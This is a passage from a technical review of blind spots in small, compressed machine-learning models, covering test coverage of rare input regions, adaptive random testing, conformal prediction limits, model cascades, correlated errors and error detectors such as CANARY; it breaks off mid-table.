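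The design effect applies to the average score and can badly mislead about rare regions. Suppose the 10,000 images come from 500 videos, and 0.2% of videos show a white dog throughout. The chance that the test contains no white dogs is 0.998^500, or 37%. With 2,080 independent photographs, the effective sample size, it would be under 2%. One should therefore count videos, not frames or the effective sample size, to judge whether a test covers rare regions.

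### Estimating what the data leave out

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a way to estimate how much of what a model meets in use is poorly represented in its data. They divide situations into discrete "states", such as a particular activity with a wrist sensor at a particular angle. Their starting point is Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method from 1953 for estimating the chance that the next observation belongs to a state that has not appeared before:

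unseen probability ≈ f_1 / n

where f_1 is the number of states that appear exactly once among n observations. To see why this works, set aside one observation at random. Its state is missing from the rest of the sample only if that state appeared once, and the chance of picking such an observation is f_1 / n.

Suppose the camera's photographs fall into 500 equally common states, each with a 0.2% share. A sample of 1,000 photographs misses each state with probability 0.135, so states absent from the sample account for about 13.5% of future photographs. The tester can estimate this share without knowing how many states exist, by dividing the number of states that appear exactly once by the sample size. Here about 135 states should appear once, and 135 / 1,000 is 13.5%.

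**Blind-spot mass** also includes states that appear a few times, but fewer than a threshold τ:

B_n(τ) = Σ_x P(x) × 1[N_n(x) < τ]

P(x) is the probability of state x in use, N_n(x) is the number of times x appears in the data, and the last term is 1 if that count is below τ and 0 otherwise. For τ = 5, Pal and colleagues report a value of 94.9% for both wrist-sensor recordings and hospital admissions.

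This means about 95% of inputs belong to states with fewer than five examples. It doesn't mean the model gets 95% of inputs wrong, or that 95% are entirely new. In the example with 500 states, blind-spot mass at τ = 5 is also about 95%, but only 13.5% of future photographs belong to states missing from the sample.

Pal and colleagues estimated P(x) for these results as the state's share of the sample, rather than with the Good–Turing formula, despite the method's name. This gives every state missing from the sample a probability of zero. In the 500-state example, the same approach would lower the estimate from 95% to about 86% on average. For the hospital data, 94.9% is the share of admissions (261 of 275) with a diagnosis code that appears fewer than five times. The other 14 admissions can belong to at most two codes. The 275 admissions are a public demonstration subset, and many more codes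 would reach five in a larger sample.

The result also depends heavily on how finely researchers divide the states. Pal and colleagues show this with 1,533 five-second windows from PAMAP2, a public collection of movement recordings:

| What defines a state | States observed | Average windows per state |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 14 | 110 |
| Activity and sensor tilt | 44 | 35 |
| Activity, tilt and intensity | 78 | 20 |

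Blind-spot mass rose when the same recordings were divided into narrower states. At τ = 5, it would be 100% if every window were its own state and zero if all windows shared one state. The 94.9% for wrist sensors came from an even finer division, so its agreement with the hospital figure is weak evidence of a general pattern.

Even a count of five can overstate how much data there is for a state. The PAMAP2 windows start every 2.5 seconds, so five of them can cover just 15 seconds of one person's movement, and this subset had only two people. The formula assumes independent observations, but overlapping windows are not independent.

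Pal and colleagues also derive what they call a coverage-imposed accuracy ceiling:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-covered states + B × accuracy in the others

This equation holds however the inputs are divided, so it limits accuracy only if the model does poorly in the thinly covered states. With B = 0.95 and perfect accuracy elsewhere, overall accuracy would be 90.5% if the model classified 90% of the inputs in those states correctly, and 52.5% if it classified half correctly. A model may do well in a rare state because that state resembles common ones. The tests of their compact model used only five windows per class, too few to measure this. Even five correct answers out of five would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 100%.

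The measure doesn't use the model's errors or confidence, so it can't identify blind spots in the sense used here, but it can help decide where to collect more data. With a threshold of 150 windows in the wrist-sensor data, falls and stair climbing needed more examples, while walking had enough.

### Failure regions in ordinary software

Software testers have long known that the inputs that make a program fail can be close together. In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Bishop examined 30 known defects in two programs written to decide when a nuclear reactor should shut down. Plots of two inputs at a time showed that each defect caused failures in contiguous regions, often with angular or elongated shapes.

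One cause is a misplaced boundary. If a program should switch formulas at 100 but switches at 110, every input in between can fail. A later step may hide some of these failures, for example by limiting the result to a permitted range, which makes the failure region smaller. Bishop cautions that the programs were fairly simple and that many of the defects were large ones found during development. Defects that survive testing may differ.

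Bishop also simulated a defect that covered 10% of the possible inputs, with each input changing by at most 3% of its range per step. Once the program had run for 100 steps without failing, it ran for more than 1,000 more on average before it failed. With independent inputs, it would have failed after about ten more. A long run without errors on slowly changing inputs, such as video from a fixed camera, is therefore weak evidence that a system is reliable.

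*A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) describes similar findings for other programs, including a small study of hypothetical missile-control software. In *Data Diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1986) suggested a way to use such findings. Because many faults cause failures only under special conditions, they proposed running the same program on several equivalent versions of an input and combining the results.

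### Spreading out the tests

If failures lie in contiguous regions, an input far from all the successful tests is more likely to fail than one beside them. **Adaptive random testing** uses this idea. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, describe its original form:

1. Run one random test.
2. Generate a fixed number of random candidates for the next test.
3. Find the distance from each candidate to the nearest test already run.
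4. Run the candidate with the largest distance, then return to step 2.

Suppose a program takes a number between 0 and 1 and has passed tests at 0.2 and 0.9. The candidates 0.25, 0.55 and 0.8 are 0.05, 0.35 and 0.1 from the nearest test, so the method runs 0.55, the farthest. Spreading tests out helps most when failures form blocks or strips. If failures are isolated points, a distant input is no more likely to fail than a nearby one.

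These comparisons take time. With k candidates per round, t tests require k × t(t − 1) / 2 distance calculations, or about 5 million for 1,000 tests with ten candidates. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, concluded that the time required probably makes the method impractical in most situations. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with deliberately inserted faults.

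In *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams*, Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2024) describe a fault that made a triangle-classifying program fail on about one input in 66,000. Adaptive testing took 47.7 minutes on average to find the fault, while random testing took 10.3 milliseconds and needed about as many tests. Even if each adaptive test were twice as likely to find this fault as a random one, adaptive testing would save time only if a test took about 165,000 times as long as a distance calculation.

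In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) replied on behalf of a group whose own version of adaptive testing needed fewer tests but took 1.6 times as long to find the first fault. He agreed that total time matters more than the number of tests, but he objected to inserted faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, because they resemble typing mistakes more than errors in a programmer's reasoning. Studies that plant blind spots in neural networks have a similar weakness.

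Biagiola and colleagues reduced the computation by keeping a running count of short sequences in all previous inputs. Their method chooses the candidate that would make these counts most varied, without comparing it to every earlier test. This saves time if a test takes at least about ten times as long as one such calculation. On six web applications, where tests took about a thousand times as long, the method reached four times as many distinct targets as random testing, though these targets were functions of the applications rather than faults.

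### Diverse tests for neural networks

The objection that calculating distances takes too long is weaker when a person has to label each test input. If labelling a photograph takes five seconds and calculating a distance takes a microsecond, one label takes as long as five million distance calculations. The objection still applies if the inputs are already labelled. *A lightweight adaptive random testing method for deep learning systems* reduces the number of calculations by dividing the test inputs into clusters and measuring distances only within each cluster. "Lightweight" in its title describes the testing method, not the network.

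Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, a group that includes Briand, tested whether diverse sets of images reveal more kinds of failure. They grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault. They then measured the diversity of a test set from the images' feature vectors in VGG-16, a separate pre-trained network:

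G = det(V Vᵀ)

Each row of V is one image's feature vector, and G is the squared volume that the vectors span. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of c, G is 1 − c², so G is 1 when the vectors are perpendicular and 0.19 when their similarity is 0.9.

Across four datasets and five networks, more diverse test sets tended to contain more faults. Neuron coverage, which measures how much of a network the test inputs activate, was not related to the number of faults. The researchers used image features both to measure diversity and to group errors into faults, so some of the association may come from how they defined a fault.

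*DeepGD* (2023) selects a diverse set of images about which the model is uncertain. It revealed more faults than the other selection methods, and random selection did far worse than any of them. But favouring uncertain predictions steers testers away from confident errors, so someone looking for blind spots should rely more on diversity. A test set chosen for diversity or uncertainty contains too many unusual inputs to give a fair estimate of overall accuracy, which still requires a random sample.

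### Why an average guarantee can fail inside a region

**Conformal prediction** lets a classifier return a set of labels that contains the right one at least, say, 95% of the time. The tester takes labelled photographs that the model did not train on, for example 999 of them, and gives each a score of 1 minus the model's probability for the right label. The 950th smallest score becomes the cutoff. For a new photograph, the set includes every label with a score no higher than the cutoff. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the cutoff.

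This is an average over all inputs. The sets could miss the right label for every white dog as long as they contained it for 95.2% of the other photographs. If white dogs then rose to 5% of photographs, overall coverage would fall to about 90%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a medical example in which a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25.

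Patients would prefer a 95% guarantee for people exactly like them. But when inputs vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate a proof by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that, for numerical predictions, any method with this guarantee must return intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that a method could satisfy any such guarantee by returning every possible answer, but this would tell the user nothing. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same impossibility result in a different way.

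The problem for a classifier is similar. A region around one photograph can be so small that the tester's data almost certainly contain nothing from it. The data would then look the same whichever label was right there. Since the method's guarantee must hold whichever label is right, its set has to include each label at least 95% of the time. With 100 classes, the average set would contain at least 95 labels.

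A weaker guarantee would cover only groups that make up at least a share δ of all inputs. Raising average coverage to 1 − αδ would provide it, where α is the acceptable miss rate in each group. White dogs make up 0.2% of inputs, so with α = 0.05, average coverage would be 1 − 0.05 × 0.002 = 99.99%. The sets would then miss the right label for at most 0.01% of all inputs, or 5% of white dogs if every miss were a white dog. But such sets could be very large, and the method above would need at least 9,999 labelled inputs to produce any set smaller than the full list of labels. Barber and colleagues prove that, for numerical predictions, no method that protects every group of a given size can do much better than this simple approach.

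Guarantees for groups named in advance are more practical. If the tester calculates a separate cutoff for white dogs, the 95% guarantee applies to them as a group. This needs at least 19 labelled white dogs, which takes about 9,500 photographs if the tester collects them at random. Barber and colleagues also study guarantees for restricted families of regions, such as balls around an input. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) describes a method that gives approximate coverage in local regions. None of these methods guarantees coverage in a blind spot outside the groups or regions it was designed for.

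### What a test report should contain

A useful report would describe the test data and any weak regions as well as the overall accuracy. Here is an invented report for a camera model compressed to 8 bits:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Model tested | The 8-bit version, on the camera's own processor |
| Test data | 10,000 frames from 500 randomly chosen videos |
| Overall error rate | 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 4.1% to 5.9% after adjusting for grouping |
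| Smallest group with a 95% chance of appearing in the test | 0.6% of videos |
| Errors with confidence above 0.9 | 240 among 6,000 predictions, compared with 180 expected from the confidence scores |
| Answers changed by compression | 200 from right to wrong, 150 from wrong to right |
| Error rate on white dogs | 54 of 60 independent photographs, or 90%, with a 95% interval of 80% to 95% |
| Overall error rate if white dogs rose to 5% of inputs | About 9.1% |

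The tester should run the version that will go into the product, since a larger model's failures only partly predict a smaller one's. The number of predictions above the confidence threshold also matters, because tiny image networks are rarely confident.

The tester collected the 60 white dogs separately because the 500 videos would contain only one on average. Those photographs should not count towards the overall error rate unless the tester weights them by how often white dogs appear in actual use. If the tester had found the group by searching the test data, they would also need new photographs to measure its error rate.

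## What can go wrong when a lightweight model is deployed?

When errors are scattered, trying again or using another device or a second model will probably give the right answer. This works much less well when errors cluster. A fixed camera keeps seeing the same object it misclassifies, and every other camera with the same weights misclassifies it too. If the camera sends only low-confidence inputs to a larger model, its confident errors go uncorrected. An attacker can also search for the region where errors cluster. There is good evidence that errors repeat and that confident errors limit what a larger model can correct, but the claims about fleets of devices and attackers rest mostly on argument.

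### One rock, many false animals

Suppose a pet camera classifies nine photographs of each animal and uses the majority answer. If each photograph has an independent 10% chance of being misclassified, the majority is wrong for fewer than one animal in 1,000. If the model instead gets all nine photographs wrong for one animal in ten and none wrong for the rest, the majority is wrong for 10% of animals. The error rate for single photographs is the same in both cases, but voting reduces errors only in the first.

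This problem has occurred with wildlife cameras in the field. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) describes a detector that searched 4.8 million photographs from the Idaho Department of Fish and Game and mistook branches and rocks for animals. Deleting detections that appeared in the same position for many frames in a row reduced these errors, so many of them must have been repeats. The detector did very well on snow even though its camera-trap training images had none, so unfamiliar scenes did not always cause errors.

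This failure is tied to a particular kind of input, but the detector wasn't running on a small device. The researchers used 16 machines, each with its own graphics processor. They don't say how confident the detector was in its false detections. Equally clear reports about small models running on devices seem to be rare.

False detections recur often enough that MegaDetector, a public animal detector, includes the *postprocessing.repeat_detection_elimination package* to remove them. A filter that removes detections repeated in one place could also remove a deer that slept there, and it wouldn't help with a white dog that the model labels a cat wherever it sits. Better detectors may not solve the problem either. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) reports that false detections caused by background clutter stayed common as detectors improved, while other kinds of error became rarer.

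Combining frames can turn an uncertain error into a confident one. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) shows a false detection beside a road with a confidence of about 0.15. In the paper's simplified example, a detection is 100 times more likely to come from a real object in that spot than from chance. A tracker that applies this ratio to a second detection multiplies the odds by 100, from 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.18 to about 18, which raises the probability that the object is real to 95%. But if the same bush caused both detections, the second one is not new evidence. The paper proposes tracking false objects as well as real ones, because a detector that processes one frame at a time can't tell them apart.

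Repetition also has an advantage: one correction can fix many errors. *ShadowWolf* (2025), a system for labelling wildlife images, found 62 similar-looking wolves in one case. It groups such images, processes them as one, and copies the result to the rest, though it would presumably copy a wrong label in the same way.

### Thousands of copies with one weakness

Two devices with the same weights give the same answer to the same input, apart from rare differences caused by hardware or software. Suppose 10,000 cameras each take one photograph a day and have an error rate of 5%. If the errors are independent, about 500 cameras are wrong each day, with a standard deviation of 22. If all the errors instead come from a kind of weather that reaches every camera on the same 5% of days, every camera is wrong on those days and none is wrong on the others. The average is still 500 a day, but the standard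 deviation is about 2,180.

This is an extreme case, because cameras in different places rarely all meet the same conditions at once. No study used here measures joint failures in a fleet of devices. The closest evidence is a hiring simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), in which 20 language models rated 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions.

In one test, every firm had the same job description and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. With 20 different language models, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model and it always gave the same scores, all the firms would interview the same people and 75% would get none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of these rejections are errors.

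The simulation also shows that applying to more firms helps less when they all use the same model. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model. However, the applicants who did get jobs under the shared model got ones they liked better on average, because offers went to fewer people, who could choose between them.

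### Confident errors stay with the small model

In a cascade, a small model answers first and passes the input to a larger one if its own confidence is below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and the small model classifies a white dog as a cat with confidence 0.9, the image never reaches the larger model, so the larger model can't correct the error.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule. Let η₁(x) be the probability that the small model is right on input x, and η₂(x) the probability that the larger one is right. Let c be the cost of calling the larger model, measured on the same scale as errors. Keeping the small model's answer has an expected loss of 1 − η₁(x), and deferring has an expected loss of 1 − η₂(x) + c. Deferring is therefore better when

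η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c

A confidence threshold differs from this rule in two ways. It uses the small model's stated confidence instead of its actual chance of being right, and it ignores the larger model's chance of being right. Both differences matter in this invented example, where c is 0.1:

| Photographs | Small model's confidence | Small model right | Larger model right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
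| Clear pictures of typical pets | 0.97 | 97% | 98% | 1 point |
| Blurred pictures | 0.60 | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| White dogs | 0.90 | 10% | 95% | 85 points |

The best rule defers only the white dogs. A threshold of 0.8 defers only the blurred pictures, where the gain isn't worth the cost.

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by the small model's true chance of being right is enough to decide which to defer, if the larger model is equally likely to be right on every input. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) has a similar result for stated confidence. If the small model is perfectly calibrated and the loss from deferring doesn't vary with its confidence, the best confidence threshold is 1 minus that loss. For example, if the larger model has a 5% error rate and deferring adds a penalty of 0.1, the loss is 0.15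 and the threshold is 0.85.

A model can still have blind spots despite this result. The earlier calibrated model gave every photograph a confidence of 0.9, so a threshold of 0.85 would keep every answer. Keeping them all is the best choice for a rule based only on confidence, but it leaves all 50 white dogs misclassified.

### Three cases where confidence falls short

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which they expected a confidence threshold to do badly:

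- **A specialist as the second model:** MobileNetV2 deferred to a larger network trained on every dog image in ImageNet but only 2% or 4% of the other images. The threshold sent it many pictures of other things, which it was bad at.
- **Random labels:** When some CIFAR-100 classes had random labels, the threshold deferred images that neither network could get right.
- **A change in class frequencies:** Some classes had 500 training images each and others had 50, but all were equally common in the test. The larger network coped better with the rare classes, and the threshold didn't take this into account.

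In all three, a learned rule did better. This rule was a very small network trained on held-out data to predict when the larger model would be right and the small one wrong. It had little or no advantage when the second network was an ordinary model trained on all the classes. It could also overfit, doing much better on its own training data than on new images.

The learned rule uses only the probabilities that the small model gives to each class. If a misclassified white dog gets the same probabilities as a white cat, the rule can't defer the dog without also deferring the cat. The experiments didn't test blind spots directly.

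### How well do recent cascades work?

Cascades often improve on a single model. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) found that, across five sets of questions, two-model cascades of language models raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 points over choosing one model. In educational scoring, *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found that three small models agreed with human markers much less on their low-confidence answers than on the answers they kept. One of the three cascades came close to the larger model's accuracy while deferring only 7% of decisions.

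The more accurate model isn't always the better one to use first in a cascade, where a model defers uncertain cases to another model. In *System Switch* (2026), which tested fast models that make decisions in games, the two most accurate models without special training had such uninformative confidence scores that deferring their least confident decisions worked no better than deferring at random. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B did worse than other models on its own but was the best first model in a cascade because it was better at judging its own answers.

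A small model can also be too uncertain to be useful. In *Conformal Cascade* (2026), the first model could answer only when its set of plausible labels contained a single label. On one collection of exam questions, Phi-3.5-mini never met this condition, so the cascade had to run both models on every question. The cascade's accuracy was 45.7%, compared with 51.0% for the larger model alone.

Engineers can train a small model to be less confident when it is wrong. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, fine-tuned small models with a two-part loss. It rewards higher confidence on examples the model gets right and pushes the probabilities towards being equal for every class on examples it gets wrong. They report that this greatly improved the selection of inputs to defer. But the method can only lower confidence on mistakes that occur in the fine-tuning data,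 which may contain no white dogs.

### Noisy images and steady mistakes

Damaged images can make such a cascade worse at choosing which inputs to defer. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) tests a small network, tuned with the method of Rabanser and colleagues, that defers to a ResNet-18. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the cascade was 92.2% accurate and the ResNet alone was 94.1% accurate. With mild noise, the ResNet was still 84% accurate, but the cascade's deferral score, where 0 means random and 1 means ideal, fell from 0.69 to about 0.35.

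Mitra and colleagues estimate that better deferral to the ResNet could have raised accuracy by about 19 points. That figure is uncertain because their numbers are inconsistent. With mild noise, they report 67% accuracy for the small network and 84% for the ResNet, which is a gap of 17 points, but they give the gap as 27. On CIFAR-100, heavy noise ruined the accuracy of both networks, so better deferral would not have helped.

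In their test with 30-frame sequences, in which each image got gradually worse, the cascade's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 80% and 85%, and the share of images it deferred fell from about 50% to between 34% and 39%. Its answers also changed less often from frame to frame, which could be mistaken for a sign of reliability.

### A second model that makes the same mistakes

Even if a confident error reaches another model, that model may repeat it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two lightweight models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, at grading text against a list of criteria. The lightweight models output only probabilities for the permitted verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch took each lightweight model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets and checked the verdicts three language models had given on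 the same cases.

When Jev gave a wrong verdict, the language models repeated it 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The language models repeated Jev's errors most often when Jev was most confident, and a cascade keeps those confident verdicts. No cascade with the same three language models as its second stage beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen on the test data. The median verdict of several judges didn't reliably beat the most accurate judge.

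Some of these "errors" may be reasonable opinions. On the six datasets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed with one another about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The Decider is cheap to run, but at 27 billion parameters it is much larger than the models on most small devices.

Kim and colleagues measured shared errors in many more models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

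| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if they chose wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Extra agreement for models from the same company | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Extra agreement for models with the same architecture | Not measured | 7.6 points |

The random baseline is probably too low, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. According to the HELM regression, if two models from different companies were both one standard deviation more accurate than average, they would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. If both were one standard deviation less accurate than average, the figure would be about 52%. Two weak models may therefore make more varied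 errors than two strong ones, although models of similar size also tended to agree more.

These percentages don't measure how often two models fail on the same question. The tiny-regime study gives an idea of this overlap for small image networks. Two of its smallest networks, which differed only in their starting weights, each repeated about 82% of the other's errors, compared with the 58% expected if their errors were independent.

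Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of inputs, and a person reviews every input on which they disagree. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.6% of inputs get a wrong answer that nobody reviews. If the second model is wrong on 80% of the inputs the first gets wrong, the figure is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 4.8%. A second small model is therefore worth adding only if testing both models on the same inputs shows that it fails on different inputs from the first.

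### An attacker chooses the inputs

White dogs made up only 0.2% of the pet camera's photographs, so errors on them barely affected its average accuracy. But an attacker can choose to send only inputs from a region with a 90% error rate, and will then succeed nine times in ten. If many devices share the same weights, an input that fools one of them also fools the others.

This claim rests mostly on reasoning, but there is some evidence for it. Paid workers in the study by Attenberg and colleagues found errors that ordinary sampling mostly missed. However, they were helping the model's owners, and the study didn't measure what a real attacker could do.

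Attackers are harder to stop from finding weak regions when a model runs locally. The operator of an online service can limit attempts and look for suspicious patterns, but someone who owns a device can test it in private. However, a weak region is useful to an attacker only if it contains inputs that serve their purpose. Mistaking white dogs for cats is a nuisance in a pet camera but probably not a security problem. For a content filter or an alarm, testers should judge a weak region by the harm it allows as well as by its size.

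### When the embeddings change

Some lightweight classifiers are a single layer trained on the feature vectors, or embeddings, of a larger model. If an update to that model changes its embeddings, the classifier can stop working. In March 2026, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this with classifiers that detect toxic comments. They used 10,000 public comments and embeddings from two Qwen language models, scaled each embedding to length 1, and trained a logistic regression. They then altered the test embeddings in one of three ways, without retraining the classifier:

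- adding random noise to every coordinate
- moving every embedding by the same amount in one direction
- rotating all the embeddings

The AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is chance level. Noise with a standard deviation below 0.01 per coordinate did little damage, but 0.02 or more was enough to make performance nearly random. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The paper reports that 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8, but its other figures imply about 80%, since confident errors made up 38.4% of the test comments and accuracy was 51.7%.

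However, the change in the embeddings was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe noise of 0.02 as 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about 1°. But they added it to each of 896 coordinates, so its total length is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, or 60% of the embedding's length. That turns the embedding by about 31°.

The result of moving every embedding in the same direction is also hard to explain. This adds nearly the same amount to every comment's score, so it should hardly change the comments' ranking or the AUROC, yet the paper reports that the AUROC collapsed too. Sahoo and colleagues simulated all the changes with a single random seed and acknowledge that real updates may behave differently.

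The study therefore shows that a classifier can stay confident after its embeddings have changed too much to be usable, but not that a typical update changes them that much. A separately trained replacement probably would change them that much, because it has its own feature space, while rounding the same model's weights usually changes them much less. At an AUROC of 0.50 the classifier is unreliable everywhere, so this failure isn't a blind spot. It resembles the shared failures above because the same update would break every copy.

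### Cheap to run and cheap to retrain

A model that runs on a device can answer without an internet connection, and the photographs or recordings it processes don't have to leave the device. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025) gives fast responses as a reason to use compact local models. Its cascade adds a statistical guarantee for the answers that come from the device rather than the cloud. The guarantee holds only on average, so it could still fail for a small region of inputs where the local model is weak.

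The clearest advantage of lightweight models is their lower cost. The language models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study cost 16 to 357 times as much as the two cheap models, each of which was significantly less accurate than the language models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. Energy savings are harder to judge. Mitra and colleagues report that their CIFAR-100 cascade produced a tenth of the large network's emissions, but the cascade sent about 79% of undamaged images to the large network, which is difficult to reconcile with such a large saving.

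A small model trained for one task can also be more accurate than a large general one. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), the small model got 92.7% of 1,218 questions right, compared with 87.5% for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Processing 1,000 questions cost $0.30 with the small model and $2.44 with Gemma. Gemma was right on only 37 of the questions the small model got wrong, so deferring to Gemma on exactly those questions would have raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

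Small models also take little compute to retrain, which helps because a blind spot found after release needs a quick repair on every device. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining safety classifiers with every update of the underlying model. Their classifiers have about 1,000 adjustable numbers and learned from 7,000 comments, so an ordinary laptop could retrain one in minutes. Keeping an up-to-date set of labelled comments for training and testing would take far more work.

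## Can blind spots be detected in use or repaired?

A deployed model has no true labels to check its answers against, so a detector has to flag errors using only the input and the model's internal vectors. Adding distance in feature space to confidence can improve detection, but the gains so far are small, and distance can't expose an error whose feature vector looks typical of the wrong class. Repairs have larger effects, and some raise accuracy on the worst group of inputs by more than 20 points. But they can also lower accuracy on other inputs, and researchers have tested them mainly on networks too large for the smallest devices.

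### What distance can add

Suppose a model labels both a white dog and a white cat as "cat" with confidence 0.90. No confidence threshold can separate them, but their feature vectors may still differ. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that confidence barely changes when a feature vector moves slightly in most directions, so the dog's vector could lie far from every cat's without any drop in confidence.

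Distance doesn't help if the network has discarded muzzle shape and placed the dog among the cats.

Distance to nearby training images is also a poor guide, by itself, to whether a model's answer is right. In 77 tests of a vision transformer with 768 features on damaged or unusual images, confidence had an average AUROC of 0.854, where AUROC is the chance that a random right answer gets a more trustworthy score than a random wrong one. Distance, measured across all classes, scored 0.494, no better than guessing.

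### CANARY, step by step

Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, combines the two signals without retraining the classifier:

1. **Remove the main feature directions.** Take the feature vectors of the training images that the model classifies correctly, and find the directions in which they vary most. Subtract up to 512 of these directions from every vector. What remains is the residual.
2. **Measure distance within the predicted class.** If the model labels a new image "cat", find the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among correctly classified training cats.
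3. **Convert to percentiles.** Let s_r be the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance, and s_m the share with a confidence no higher than the new image's. Low values are suspicious.
4. **Combine.** The final score is w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r. The weight w is the one that ranks errors best on ordinary validation images.

Suppose the white dog's confidence is at the 30th percentile, and only 1% of correctly classified images have a larger distance. With w = 0.8, its score is 0.8 × ln 0.30 + 0.2 × ln 0.01 = −1.88. An image with a typical distance (s_r = 0.5) would get the same score if its confidence were at the 11th percentile, so the dog's large distance makes it considerably more suspicious. With w = 0.95, the equivalent confidence would drop only to about the 24th percentile.

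The first step removes the main directions because they mostly separate the classes, which confidence already reflects. But on Swin-B, a network where CANARY helped a lot, removing anywhere from 0 to 512 directions changed the combined AUROC by less than 0.001, so the step matters less than this reason suggests. It does save memory, because the device can store 256 numbers per training image instead of 768.

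### Consistent but small gains

Shin and Kim tested five networks under 77 conditions each, 385 in total. Seventy-five of the conditions used ImageNet photographs damaged in one of 15 ways, such as blur, at one of five strengths. The other two used ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are difficult for classifiers, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

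CANARY matched or beat confidence on AUROC in 379 of the 385 conditions, and never trailed it by more than 0.0002. It matched or beat confidence in 382 conditions on the main measure, which compares error rates among accepted answers at every possible threshold. Most of the conditions reuse the same photographs, so the results are far from independent.

| Network | AUROC of confidence, ordinary photographs | Weight on confidence | Average gain, 77 conditions | Gain on ImageNet-R |
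|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.88 points | 2.80 points |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.79 points | 1.91 points |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.45 points | 1.46 points |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.12 points | 0.62 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.08 points | 0.17 points |

Even at its largest average gain, CANARY puts about nine more of every 1,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer in the correct order. These figures also include errors made with low confidence, so they don't measure how many confident errors it catches.

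The gains are largest for models whose confidence scores are worst at ranking errors. Shin and Kim call this the headroom law, and an engineer can use it to estimate the benefit using ordinary validation data. To check that the pattern wasn't just due to differences between architectures, they compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with different fine-tuning. The version with the weaker confidence ranking gained 0.42 points, compared with 0.08 for the other. Fine-tuning changes the features as well as the confidence scores, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the cause.

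Smaller networks made modest gains. ViT-S/16, a smaller version of ViT-B/16, improved in all 77 conditions, but by less than half a point on ImageNet-R. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 gained an average of 0.44 points across 75 combinations of image damage type and strength.

### Why distance made ShiftGuard worse

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) found that adding distance made error detection worse for a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% accuracy. Confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.923 and distance alone 0.822. Combining both with entropy, which measures how spread out the class probabilities are, gave 0.881.

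The combined score did worst relative to confidence among the predictions ranked safest. The 5,000 predictions ranked safest by confidence contained 8 errors, while the 5,000 ranked safest by the combined score contained 34.

The two studies differ in nearly every choice that could matter:

| | CANARY | ShiftGuard |
|---|---|---|
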